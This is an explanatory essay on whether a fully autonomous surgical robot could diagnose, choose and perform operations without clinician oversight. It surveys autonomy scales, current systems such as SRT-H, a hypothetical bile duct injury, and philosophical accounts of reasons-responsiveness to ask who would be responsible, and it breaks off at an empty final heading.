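# A fully autonomous surgical robot and who would be responsible for what it does

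## What would it mean for a robot to operate without oversight?

A surgical robot is a machine in which a computer controls the movement of an instrument that enters the body. Most in hospitals today reproduce the movements of a surgeon's hands. A fully autonomous one would examine a patient, make a diagnosis, choose an operation and perform it without a clinician approving the plan or watching. No such robot exists. Using one would remove the person patients, hospitals and courts now turn to first when an operation goes wrong.

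In ordinary surgery, a doctor diagnoses the patient, approves a treatment plan (usually her own), and then either operates or supervises someone who does. An unsupervised surgical robot would take over all of these tasks. The patient would still have to consent, but something other than a clinician would have to obtain that consent. Here, saying that the robot "chooses" or "decides" means only that its computations settle the question and no person does. This leaves open whether the robot responds to reasons in any richer sense.

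A fully autonomous surgical robot would by definition have no live supervision, but it could still have institutional oversight. Live supervision means that a clinician approves the plan or watches the operation and can step in. Institutional oversight means that hospitals and regulators act before and after operations by approving the robot, restricting it to certain patients, auditing its results and investigating incidents. A regulator can withdraw a robot that has injured patients, but it cannot step in during an operation to stop the robot from clipping the wrong duct.

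*Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) describes what institutional oversight of learning machines might include: a record of every action, dataset and model, and monitoring that automatically suspends a system once it crosses a set threshold. This oversight would be in addition to a surgeon who keeps final authority. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgeon-controlled robotics, recommends that every automated function have a declared operating domain, known failure modes, override rights and an accountable supervisor. An unsupervised robot could have the first two, but nobody would hold override rights during the operation, and any accountable supervisor would be absent.

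### The six levels

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the six-step scale of autonomy that later writers on surgical robots have mostly adopted or adapted. Medical robots had no such scale before then, although self-driving cars did.

- Level 0, no autonomy. The robot follows the user's commands. A machine that shrinks the surgeon's hand movements into finer ones still belongs here, because the output is the motion she wanted.
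- Level 1, robot assistance. The surgeon has continuous control and the robot gives mechanical guidance, for instance by resisting when she moves a tool towards a forbidden region.
- Level 2, task autonomy. The surgeon starts a specific task and the robot performs it alone. She marks where a row of stitches should go, the robot sews, and she watches and intervenes if necessary.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot generates strategies for a task. A person selects one, or approves the one that the robot has selected, and the robot then works without close oversight.
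- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor. Yang and colleagues compare it to a "robotic resident", a trainee who performs the surgery while an attending surgeon, the senior doctor on the case, supervises.
- Level 5, full autonomy. No human is necessary. This is a "robotic surgeon" that can perform an entire operation, or, on a broad reading, every operation that a general surgeon performs.

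The 2017 editorial that proposed the levels described level 5 as science fiction. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group with a few members in common, says that nobody has achieved it yet. The editorial also raises the possibility that the medical profession could license a robotic surgeon as it licenses human ones, so that an institution would oversee the robot without anyone supervising it live.

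A level 4 robot makes medical decisions, but an attending surgeon supervises it. A robot operating without oversight would therefore have to be a level 5 machine, or a level 4 machine working without its supervisor.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the scale in which a level 4 robot can normally finish an operation by itself, but may hand control to the surgeon or ask her for information when its uncertainty exceeds the limits of guaranteed safety. A level 5 robot has to cope with every adverse condition without asking for help. Without a surgeon, a level 4 robot would still reach points where it was designed to ask for help. It would then have to continue beyond what anyone has shown to be safe, or stop with the patient still open on the table.

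Lee and colleagues add that a surgeon may supervise at any level, including level 5. A level therefore describes what a machine can do, not who supervises it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly separates what the robot can sense, plan or execute from who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. A single number hides this difference between capability and oversight. An unsupervised surgical robot combines a very capable machine with an arrangement that gives no clinician a role.

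### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report on medical electrical equipment, describes autonomy in more detail than a single number can. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022), the report divides autonomy into four functions: generating possible courses of action, selecting one, executing it, and monitoring how it is going. A person, the machine, or both together can perform each function.

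Lee and colleagues used these functions to write their own definitions of the levels:

| Function | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| Select | Surgeon | Surgeon, who may also revise the plan | Robot |
| Execute | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Robot | Robot |
| Monitor | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Robot; the surgeon may watch too | Robot |

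(The numbering at the bottom of the scale varies a little. Lee and colleagues put remotely operated robots at level 1, where Yang and colleagues have them at level 0.)

In the table, whether the surgeon is still the one who decides depends on a single cell, the one for selection. At level 3, the robot already does most of the work, but the surgeon still makes the selection, so the decision is hers. At level 4, under the same definitions, the robot also selects, and the surgeon only approves the result and supervises.

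The four functions do not include diagnosis. They depend on somebody having already established that the patient has a particular disease and that treating it is the goal. Lee and colleagues partly fill this gap at level 5 by including "preoperative workflows" in what the robot handles. The gap matters a good deal for an unsupervised robot, because it can perform all four functions flawlessly while acting on a wrong diagnosis.

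### Does level 4 already exist?

Published sources describe the machines in much the same way but disagree about what level of autonomy to assign them. Gumbs and colleagues hold that level 4 is already ordinary practice. In laser surgery to correct eyesight, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In joint replacement, the surgeon validates a plan and matches it to the patient's anatomy, and a robot then mills the cavity for the implant. In both cases, the surgeon supervises while the machine removes the tissue. Gumbs and colleagues also call the cardiac pacemaker level 5 "in all but name", because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

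Others rate the same kind of work lower. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot, the TSolution One, at level 3 and found no level 4 or 5 robots among those cleared for sale in the United States. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns level 2 to dental robots that drill into the jaw following a preoperative plan. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* rates robots that take blood samples at level 3, while *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons* rates them at up to level 4.

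The main question is whether carrying out an approved plan counts as deciding. Gumbs and colleagues consider whether the surgeon or the robot does the cutting, and they acknowledge that the autonomy in their examples is "programmed rather than learned". Lee and colleagues consider who came up with the plan and who picked it. By that test, laser eye surgery would be about level 2, because the surgeon supplies the parameters. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues similarly classify a water jet that removes prostate tissue as level 2, because the surgeon has traced the outline on an ultrasound scan, even though the jet cuts by itself.

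Attanasio and colleagues also distinguish automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system behaves predictably and makes small corrections, but it fails when conditions change too much. One example is a laser that compensates for small movements of the eye. An autonomous system can respond to a large change by making a new plan.

The lower scores fit the 2017 scale better, because its level 3 explicitly covers a robot whose strategy a person approves, which is a fair description of the bone mill. But whichever score the laser or the mill gets, a surgeon diagnosed the patient, chose the operation and approved the plan. A good safety record for such machines is therefore weak evidence about a robot that would have to do all three itself. Pacemakers show that people accept a device that acts on the heart with nobody watching, but a doctor decides that each patient needs one, and a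 pacemaker does far fewer things than a surgeon does.

### The gallbladder case

In a hypothetical case, a patient comes to hospital with pain under the right ribs. The robot diagnoses an inflamed gallbladder, decides to remove it, and begins the operation. It then mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it.

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short side branch, the cystic duct, joins it to the main channel that carries bile from the liver to the intestine. This channel is called the common hepatic duct above the junction and the common bile duct below it. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon must close and cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the organ with blood, but leave the main channel intact. A patient whose main channel is damaged may face reconstructive surgery, repeated infections of the bile ducts and a shorter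 life.

The two ducts are easy to confuse, especially when inflammation has scarred the tissue around them. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025), a review of keyhole gallbladder removal, names misidentification as the main mechanism of major injuries, which occur in about 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. About a third of bile duct injuries occur in operations by surgeons who have already done more than 200 of them. *Biliary Complications Postlaparoscopic Cholecystectomy* cites a report that traced 97% of the errors to a visual illusion and only 3% to faulty technique, so a steadier hand would have helped very few of those patients.

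Surgeons guard against the illusion with a check called the critical view of safety. Abdallah and colleagues give three requirements. The surgeon frees the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver bed. She clears the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the small area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the underside of the liver. She then confirms that only two structures enter the gallbladder. She looks from the front and from behind, and pauses to confirm what she has seen before clipping and cutting.

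Surgeons cannot always get the critical view of safety. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 41 patients of one surgeon, who could not get the view in six of them because of dense scarring. He removed only part of the gallbladder in those six, and injured no bile duct in any of the 41. In a seventh patient he got the view but noticed an abnormal duct draining into the gallbladder, and again left part of the organ behind to avoid damaging the duct. The sample is small, but the seventh case shows that a surgeon can get the view and still have reason to change the plan. A robot in his place would need to recognise both when it has failed to get the view and when getting it is not enough.

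The case has three variants, one for each thing that the missing clinician would have done.

In the first case, the diagnosis is wrong. For example, the robot removes a healthy gallbladder without any surgical error, but the patient's pain came from a stomach ulcer and continues after the operation.

In the second variant, the diagnosis is right and the surgery faultless, but the patient would have declined it, and the robot never found that out. Abdallah and colleagues recommend operating on acute inflammation ideally within 72 hours of the first symptoms, whereas at Kumar and colleagues' hospital such patients first recovered without surgery and had a planned operation later. A patient who understood both options might well prefer to wait.

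In the third, which is the case as first described, the patient has the disease and agreed to the operation, but the robot misreads the anatomy and makes the wrong cut.

Live supervision might have prevented any of the three, but it guarantees nothing, because an attending surgeon who watches the same camera picture as the robot may be misled by the same illusion. How much protection she adds is an empirical question, but she is certainly a person who approved the plan and could have told the robot to stop.

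### What "responsible" can mean

Asking who is responsible for the severed duct runs together at least four questions.

Causal responsibility concerns what caused the injury. The immediate cause was the robot's cut, and the earlier causes were the code that misread the image and the hospital's decision to buy the robot.

The duties of a role are what someone has to do because of the position they hold. A surgeon has to obtain the critical view before she cuts, a manufacturer has to test its product, and a hospital has to maintain it.

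Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if others can fairly praise or blame them for it. Causing harm is not enough, since a surgeon who took every care but injured a patient because of anatomy that nobody could have foreseen may deserve no blame.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. It can exist without moral blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake.

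With an ordinary surgical robot, one person usually holds all four kinds of responsibility. Attanasio and colleagues report that Intuitive Surgical, which makes the remotely operated da Vinci robot, has been able to claim that the surgeon is wholly responsible unless the equipment fails, because the machine takes no part in the decisions. Whether or not that claim is right, it depends on a surgeon operating the robot. In the gallbladder case, the robot made the cut, no one obviously had the duty to check the anatomy, and it is unclear who could be blamed or who would have to pay.

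## How close are present systems to such a robot?

The robot in the gallbladder case would have to work out what is wrong with the patient, choose an operation and carry it out. Researchers have mostly worked on these three abilities separately, and have got furthest with the last. But the machines that already cut soft tissue in patients by themselves, such as the water jet for the prostate, carry out one narrow task that a doctor has set up. The experimental robots that operate on internal organs with a surgeon's instruments have done single stages of an operation, or very short operations, on animals or on organs taken from them.

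### Diagnosing the patient

Much diagnostic AI reads medical images, and lung cancer is a well-studied example. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (Petrella and Rizzo, 2026) reviews this work for chest surgeons. Some programs search low-dose CT scans for nodules, small spots that may be tumours, and often do so at least as well as radiologists. They find up to 94.6% of real nodules (sensitivity) and correctly pass up to 93.6% of clear scans (specificity).

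Models are less accurate on harder diagnostic tasks. One model trained to tell invasive nodules from non-invasive ones scored 0.77 on 118 nodules it had not seen before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random invasive nodule above a random non-invasive one. Another program, which identified the type of cancer from microscope images, was right for 89% of adenocarcinomas but only 60% of squamous cell carcinomas, which was still better than the specialists it was compared with. Petrella and Rizzo add that most of the screening models lack robust external validation, which means testing on patients from outside the group that supplied the training data.

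Even the best of these figures would be a problem without a doctor. Suppose a test with a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 93.6% were used to screen 1,000 people, ten of whom had the disease. It would find nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 63 of the 990 healthy people. If a radiologist checks the flagged scans, a false alarm may lead to nothing more than a second look. An unsupervised robot would have nobody to check them, so it would need either a much more accurate test or further tests of its own before it operated.

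The programs also rely on a doctor to decide what to investigate. The doctor suspected lung disease, or enrolled the patient in screening, and ordered the scan. In the gallbladder case, the robot has to find out whether the pain comes from the gallbladder, the stomach or somewhere else. A program that reads gallbladder scans very well could still miss the ulcer in the first variant of the case, because nothing would have led it to look at the stomach.

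### Choosing an operation

After a diagnosis, someone has to judge whether the patient is fit for surgery, whether another treatment would serve her better, and whether she wants the operation. AI research has dealt mainly with fitness. Surgeons have long used risk indexes, such as the Goldman index for the heart and the Torrington index for the lungs, to sort patients into broad classes. Neural networks can instead make a prediction for each patient. Petrella and Rizzo cite one study in which a neural network predicted how patients would fare after lung surgery with nearly 100% sensitivity and specificity. That result seems doubtful, because recovery depends partly on events during and after the operation, which records made beforehand can't include.

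Choosing a treatment also takes more than a prediction of risk. Another model in the same review predicts with 76% accuracy whether a lung cancer will respond to a particular type of targeted drug. A doctor could have both predictions and still not know whether a patient should have the operation or the drug, because that depends partly on how the patient weighs a risky cure against a longer illness. The second variant of the gallbladder case goes wrong because the patient would have declined, and even a perfectly accurate prediction of surgical risk would not have prevented that error.

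Petrella and Rizzo treat all these programs as decision support, in which the program supplies a number and a doctor decides. For example, a clinician can make adjustments while using a risk model for consultations before anaesthesia.

### Operating: the robots in hospitals

For the third ability, Lee and colleagues reviewed 37,981 records from the databases of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. They found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher.

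One of the three level 3 robots is TSolution One, the bone mill mentioned earlier, which draws up its own plan for each patient. The second, iSR'obot Mona Lisa, proposes where to take samples from a prostate. The doctor can change the plan, and the robot then moves a needle guide into position. The third, ARTAS iX, harvests hair follicles for transplants, tracking each follicle and adjusting when the patient moves. All three choose how to carry out a task after a person has decided that it should be done. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the other in 2015, and it cleared no new robot at that level in the following eight years.

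In March 2025 the FDA cleared a semi-autonomous knee replacement robot made by Monogram, according to ORTHOWORLD, and in July Monogram began a clinical study of a version that it calls fully autonomous. MedTech Dive reports that the company completed an operation on a patient in Ahmedabad, India, and described it as the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw. The study is to cover 102 knee replacements, with three months of follow-up. Zimmer Biomet, which has since bought Monogram, plans to launch the autonomous version in late 2027 or early 2028, MedTech Dive reports.

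"Fully autonomous" means less here than it does at level 5. Zimmer Biomet (2025) calls the machine a "surgeon-guided fully autonomous version", so a surgeon is present and takes part in the operation. Bone also suits a robot because it is rigid and keeps the shape it had on the CT scan, so a plan made the day before still fits. A bile duct, by contrast, stretches when an instrument pulls on it, and fat and scar tissue may hide it until someone clears them away.

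### STAR and SRT-H

Soft tissue has therefore been the harder test. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, stitched pig intestine in 2016, and a later version did so by keyhole surgery in four live pigs in 2022. The 2022 robot needed special marks on the tissue, a highly controlled environment and a rigid plan fixed in advance, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, whose group worked on STAR, compared it to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route.

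His group's next system dropped the marks and the fixed plan. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, a Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer developed at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical. It controls a da Vinci robot in place of the surgeon, and its task was the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal.

Two neural networks share the work. Engineers call each of them a policy, meaning a rule that turns what the cameras show into what should happen next. The technical summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the sequence:

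1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest frames from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical field.
2. It produces a task instruction in words, such as an instruction to place the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a correction flag, which is true if something has gone wrong, and a corrective instruction, such as one to move the right arm to the right.
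3. If the flag is false, the task instruction goes to the low-level policy. If it is true, the corrective instruction goes instead.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with pictures from the endoscope and from two cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement for the robot's arms.

Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can also overrule the high-level policy by speaking to the robot.

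Both policies came from imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded human actions. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings, which cover more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. They last about 20 hours and include the instruments' movements as well as video. Two research assistants without clinical jobs made the recordings after a surgical resident had trained them, although The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) said that the robot had watched videos of university surgeons. The assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors short of closing, so that they could repeat a movement many times on one organ before completing it.

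In some of the demonstrations, the person at the controls deliberately missed a grasp or put the gripper in the wrong place, and then showed how to recover. In training, the correction flag was true for these recordings and false for the ordinary ones. Without the recovery recordings, the robot would have had no examples to imitate when its own operations began to go wrong.

### What SRT-H did, and what people did for it

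The test covered 17 tasks. The robot had to grasp the neck of the gallbladder, put two clips close together at the bottom of the left tube and a third at the top, and cut the tube. It then had to do the same to the right tube. After every clip or cut it had to return to a starting position, and each return counted as a task. Kim and colleagues report that it completed the sequence on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which had been used in its training.

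Long sequences are difficult because errors accumulate. A robot that got each task right 95% of the time, with no way to recover, would finish all 17 tasks only about 42% of the time (0.95 to the power of 17). SRT-H therefore depends heavily on detecting and correcting small mistakes. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), shows it recovering from three: the grasper misses the gallbladder, the clip applier overshoots its target, and the clip applier goes for both tubes at once instead of one.

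*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy was 97% accurate in choosing the next task, 95% in deciding whether a correction was necessary, and 70% in choosing which of 18 corrective movements to make. Errors in choosing the movement were probably tolerable because a new instruction followed within seconds, before much had happened, but a new instruction cannot correct a cut through the wrong duct.

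Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. They tried it without corrective instructions, without the cameras on the instruments, without an extra round of training for the high-level policy, and with one network instead of two. They compared success, time and recovery from errors, and concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but the robot took nearly 41% longer. Neither the robot nor the surgeon clipped or cut anything, so that both could work on the same organs.

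The robot still worked when the researchers changed its starting position in some trials and used red dye to imitate blood in others. But the dye only changed how the tissue looked. The organs had no circulation, so a torn artery could not flood the view with blood, and they did not move with breathing. People reloaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would, but this matters little for autonomy because another machine could presumably do it.

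The preparation of the organs matters much more. Before the training data were recorded, a person dissected each gallbladder until the critical view of safety was reached. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because their anatomy was abnormal, for instance where the artery branched or crossed the duct. In the eight tests too, the robot started only at the clipping stage. Its instructions referred to a "left tube" and a "right tube", usually the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which were already fixed in the set-up as the two structures to cut.

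The third variant of the gallbladder case goes wrong at exactly that point, in telling one duct from another. SRT-H's perfect score says almost nothing about how often a robot would make that mistake, because the preparation removed most of the opportunities. (How much eight successes could prove even about clipping is a separate question, and a matter for the evidence of safety.)

Other groups are working on the missing stages. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that separates the gallbladder from the liver. It finds the boundary between the two organs in the camera image, stretches the gallbladder with one arm and dissects with the other, updating the boundary as the tissue changes shape. This system too was tested ex vivo, on pig livers.

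### Operations on live animals

A group in Seoul has gone further in one respect, by letting a learned policy cut tissue in living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained the policy to remove a rabbit's appendix. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits, and then used the policy to operate on four others with two robot arms.

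The robot completed three of the four operations on rabbits. In each of the three, it went from the first approach to the final cut, made with an electrically heated instrument, in a single run of 15 to 34 seconds, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, a safety mechanism stopped one arm at the handover, before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later with no visible abnormality.

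The surgeon still placed the instruments, handed over control, could take it back at any moment, and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in. Yee and colleagues had wanted a network to recognise the phase from the video, but in the live animals its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. They say that they do not claim full autonomy.

By contrast, SRT-H's high-level policy picked the next task with 97% accuracy. The systems differ, and the two figures measure slightly different things, but both systems depend on recognising from a picture how far the operation has got. The Seoul system failed at this when the picture came from the endoscope used in the live operations. Yee and colleagues also found that training first on dead rabbits hardly helped once they had enough recordings from live ones, and they conclude that a policy for live tissue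 has to train on live tissue. If the same holds for gallbladders, SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations may be of limited use in a patient.

Developers often measure such a policy's accuracy by how closely its movements match recorded ones, but a closer match does not necessarily mean a safer policy. When Yee and colleagues compared several versions in a simulator, the share of runs in which an instrument strayed past a safety limit rose from 6% to 69% as the match improved.

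Another system works throughout complete operations on living tissue, but it only adjusts what the lead surgeon sees as the operation moves through its phases. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, the picture was better than with a human assistant and the reported workload was lower.

The operations that drew the most prominent headlines in 2026 involved no autonomy. In July, ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) described two operations by the University of California San Diego. In one, a humanoid robot and a surgeon removed a gallbladder together, and in the other, two humanoids worked as a pair. Outlook Business' *Who Is 'Surgie'?* reports that trained surgeons controlled every movement from a distance, which is level 0 on the 2017 scale, the same as a da Vinci. The experiment tested whether a human-shaped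 machine can hold ordinary instruments and fit into an ordinary operating room, which is useful to know but has no bearing on who makes the decisions.

### What the public programmes aim for

The United States government is funding robots that would be more autonomous than any of these systems. ARPA-H, its agency for ambitious health research, has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to a programme called Autonomous Interventions and Robotics. The programme mainly targets thrombectomy, in which a doctor passes a thin tube through the arteries to the brain and removes the clot causing a stroke. Only about 12% of the Americans who need the procedure get it, and half the population lives more than an hour from an advanced centre. Four teams are building robots to perform thrombectomies, a fifth is building a simulator to test them, and two more are developing tiny robots that move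 through the body by themselves.

The programme's teams must show autonomous capabilities on a laboratory bench or in a biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. The programme could therefore meet its final milestone without a robot operating on a living patient.

ARPA-H had earlier awarded up to $12 million to a team under Robert Webster, an engineer at Vanderbilt University. In Vanderbilt University's *Quest to develop fully autonomous surgical robot attracts award* (2024), he predicts that fully autonomous surgical robots "will transform medicine". Webster is also one of many co-authors on the 2026 roadmap on autonomous and microrobotic surgery, which is much less enthusiastic about complete automation. For procedures inside blood vessels, Yang and colleagues see "minimal need to completely automate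 a procedure". They argue that in a thrombectomy, steering through the vessels is the hard part and should be automated first, while local staff with modest training can get the tube into the artery. They would have the system propose a plan for each step, a clinician approve it, and a physician supervise closely.

The two positions are compatible if partial automation is a stage on the way to full autonomy. But if Yang and colleagues are right about where the benefit lies, the last steps towards an unsupervised robot would help patients least and remove the most protection. The best counterargument is that some rural hospitals have no specialist available. Yang and colleagues propose having a specialist supervise remotely, but this works only where there is a reliable connection and a specialist is free.

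### Joining the three abilities

No one appears to have built a single system that diagnoses a patient, chooses the treatment and performs the operation. *The robotic PIANO* states that the experimental successes "do not establish autonomous management of an operation or patient".

Connecting the existing parts would not be enough either, because each depends on a judgement that a person now makes. Someone has to order the right scan before the program can read it, propose an operation before the risk model can be used, and expose the right two tubes before SRT-H can start.

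Errors would also pass unchecked from one part to the next. SRT-H can correct a missed grasp because the miss is visible on camera a moment later. A wrong diagnosis may produce no visible sign during the operation, so the robot could clip and cut a healthy gallbladder without making any correction. Even if something did look wrong, SRT-H could respond only with its 17 tasks and 18 corrective movements, none of which is to stop and reconsider. The surgeon in Kumar and colleagues' report did reconsider, and changed the operation because of what he found during it.

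## Which reasons could the robot respond to, compared with a surgeon?

A surgeon who changes the operation because of an abnormal duct is responding to a reason, in this case a fact that counts against his plan. An unsupervised robot would often encounter such facts, and some would have nothing to do with anatomy. Philosophers of moral responsibility have worked out in some detail what responding to a reason requires. They had people in mind, but much of what they propose concerns how a decision would change if the facts were different, which we can also ask about a machine.

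### Guidance control

On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had "guidance control" of it. As Todd and Tognazzini explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008), an agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately reasons-responsive. The mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia. It is her own if she has taken responsibility for it, which rules out brainwashing, for example.

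Moderate responsiveness has two parts. Both concern situations where the agent has a sufficient reason to act differently, meaning a reason strong enough to decide what the agent should do.

- Regular receptivity. With the same kind of mechanism at work, the agent would recognise such reasons across a range of possible situations. Those situations have to form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons have to be moral ones.
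- Weak reactivity. With the same kind of mechanism at work, there is at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises such a reason and acts differently because of it.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the ticket had cost $5 million, she would have seen the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it, so she has some receptivity. But suppose she would not have seen $6 million as too much. Nobody could make sense of that, and on Fischer and Ravizza's account she lacks the receptivity that responsibility requires. The pattern has to be understandable to a third party who knows the agent's values and beliefs, according to a passage from the book that Coates and Swenson (2012) quote in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*.

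Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a whole pattern of receptivity but only a single instance of reactivity. Recognising one reason shows very little, because the ticket buyer may balk at $5 million without understanding why price matters. Reactivity, they believe, is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. Also, if responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason they recognised, nobody could be responsible for knowingly doing wrong, since someone who does so sees a good reason to stop and carries on anyway.

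Critics think a single instance is not enough. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, but he would have left the house if it had been on fire, so he counts as weakly reactive. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept this result. They say Fred is morally responsible for staying at home, unlike someone with a truly irresistible urge, but is not necessarily to blame. Coates and Swenson report that another critic, Michael McKenna, would require more than one situation in which the agent reacts.

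### Changing one reason at a time

The account suggests a test. Hold the mechanism fixed, change one fact that bears on the decision, and ask whether the decision would change.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, apply much the same idea to machines. They combine Fischer and Ravizza's account with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Their example is a military system that has to detect whether children are present at a target. The system must register children when they are there and register their absence when they are not. A system that always reported children would meet the first condition but be useless. The system's behavior must also respond to its users' moral reasons, so that the presence of children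 changes the plan as well as the report. They allow that a system that works with probabilities can qualify if it is reliable enough for the purpose.

Holding a robot's mechanism fixed means keeping the same software, training and sensors. An update produces a different mechanism, so earlier results may no longer apply. For a surgeon, it means keeping the same habits of judgement and the same condition, so if she was tired, she must also be tired in the imagined case.

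The gallbladder case starts with a patient for whom the operation is right. Her gallbladder is inflamed, her anatomy is clear, she understands the operation and wants it, and nobody else needs the operating theatre. The table changes one of these facts at a time. The robot in the table combines kinds of parts that researchers have already built: a program that reads scans, a model that predicts surgical risk, and a policy trained by imitation to operate, like SRT-H. Nobody has built that combination, so the entries are inferences from what each part takes in and can do.

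| What changes | Surgeon | Robot made from present parts | What the robot would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The anatomy is unclear | Usually notices and can remove only part of the organ, but may fall for an illusion | Has no instruction for stopping to reconsider, and relies on a person to expose the two tubes | A check for the critical view, and a safe alternative if the check fails |
| An artery suddenly bleeds | Presses on it, and may open the abdomen | Has coped with red dye, but has not faced flowing blood | Training on real bleeding, and a way to control it |
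| The history points to an ulcer | Orders another test, if she has read the history | Goes ahead, unless the history is an input to the diagnostic program | A diagnosis that starts from the complaint and not from the scan |
| The patient fears surgery more than pain | May find out by talking to her, or may not ask | Goes ahead, because the risk model has no place for fear | A conversation that can end with no operation |
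| The patient refuses blood on religious grounds | Plans around it, and may advise against operating | Can withhold blood if someone enters the refusal, but leaves the rest of the plan as it was | A link from the refusal to the choice of operation and the point at which to stop |
| A relative doubts that the patient was fit to consent | Postpones, and assesses her again | Goes ahead on the signed form | A way to receive the doubt and reopen the question |
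| A sicker patient needs the theatre | Waits, if waiting is safe | Goes ahead, because it has data on one patient only | Data on other patients, and a rule for ranking them |

The surgeon's column describes a competent surgeon on an ordinary day, and real surgeons will sometimes do worse. But even a poor surgeon could respond to any of the seven facts if someone told her about it. Telling the robot about most of them would make no difference, because it has no way to represent the information.

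### Reasons that nobody represented

Which reasons a surgical robot can respond to depends on how engineers build it. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, contrasts systems whose engineers write out the steps from input to output with systems that learn the steps themselves. In the first kind, a fact can count against operating only if an engineer thought of it and wrote a rule for it. In the second, the fact has to appear in the training examples, and the right answer in those examples has to depend on it.

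All the demonstrations used to train SRT-H begin after someone has decided to remove the gallbladder, and none shows a surgeon looking at the organ and deciding to leave it alone. Even perfect imitation of these recordings can't teach the robot when not to operate.

A robot with a tick box for refusing blood would reliably withhold it. But a bleed that would otherwise be a nuisance may kill a patient who refuses transfusion, and a surgeon who understands this will consider treating her without an operation, dissect more cautiously and stop sooner. The surgeon will also ask what exactly the patient refuses, because some people who won't accept donated blood will accept their own if a machine collects and returns it. If the robot changed nothing except the transfusion, its pattern of responses would be a little like the ticket buyer's, because it would respond to the refusal at one point and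 ignore it at others where it matters just as much.

Fear is harder for a robot to respond to, because patients express it in so many ways. In one of Porter's invented cases, a lifting robot in a care home is designed to adapt to each resident's preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preference in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot misreads it, pulls too hard and hurts his shoulders and wrists. Similarly, a frightened patient may say that she will do whatever the doctor thinks best, then ask about the anaesthetic for the third time. A surgeon might notice her fear, but a robot that records her answer to a standard question would record that she agreed.

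### Blindness to a single reason

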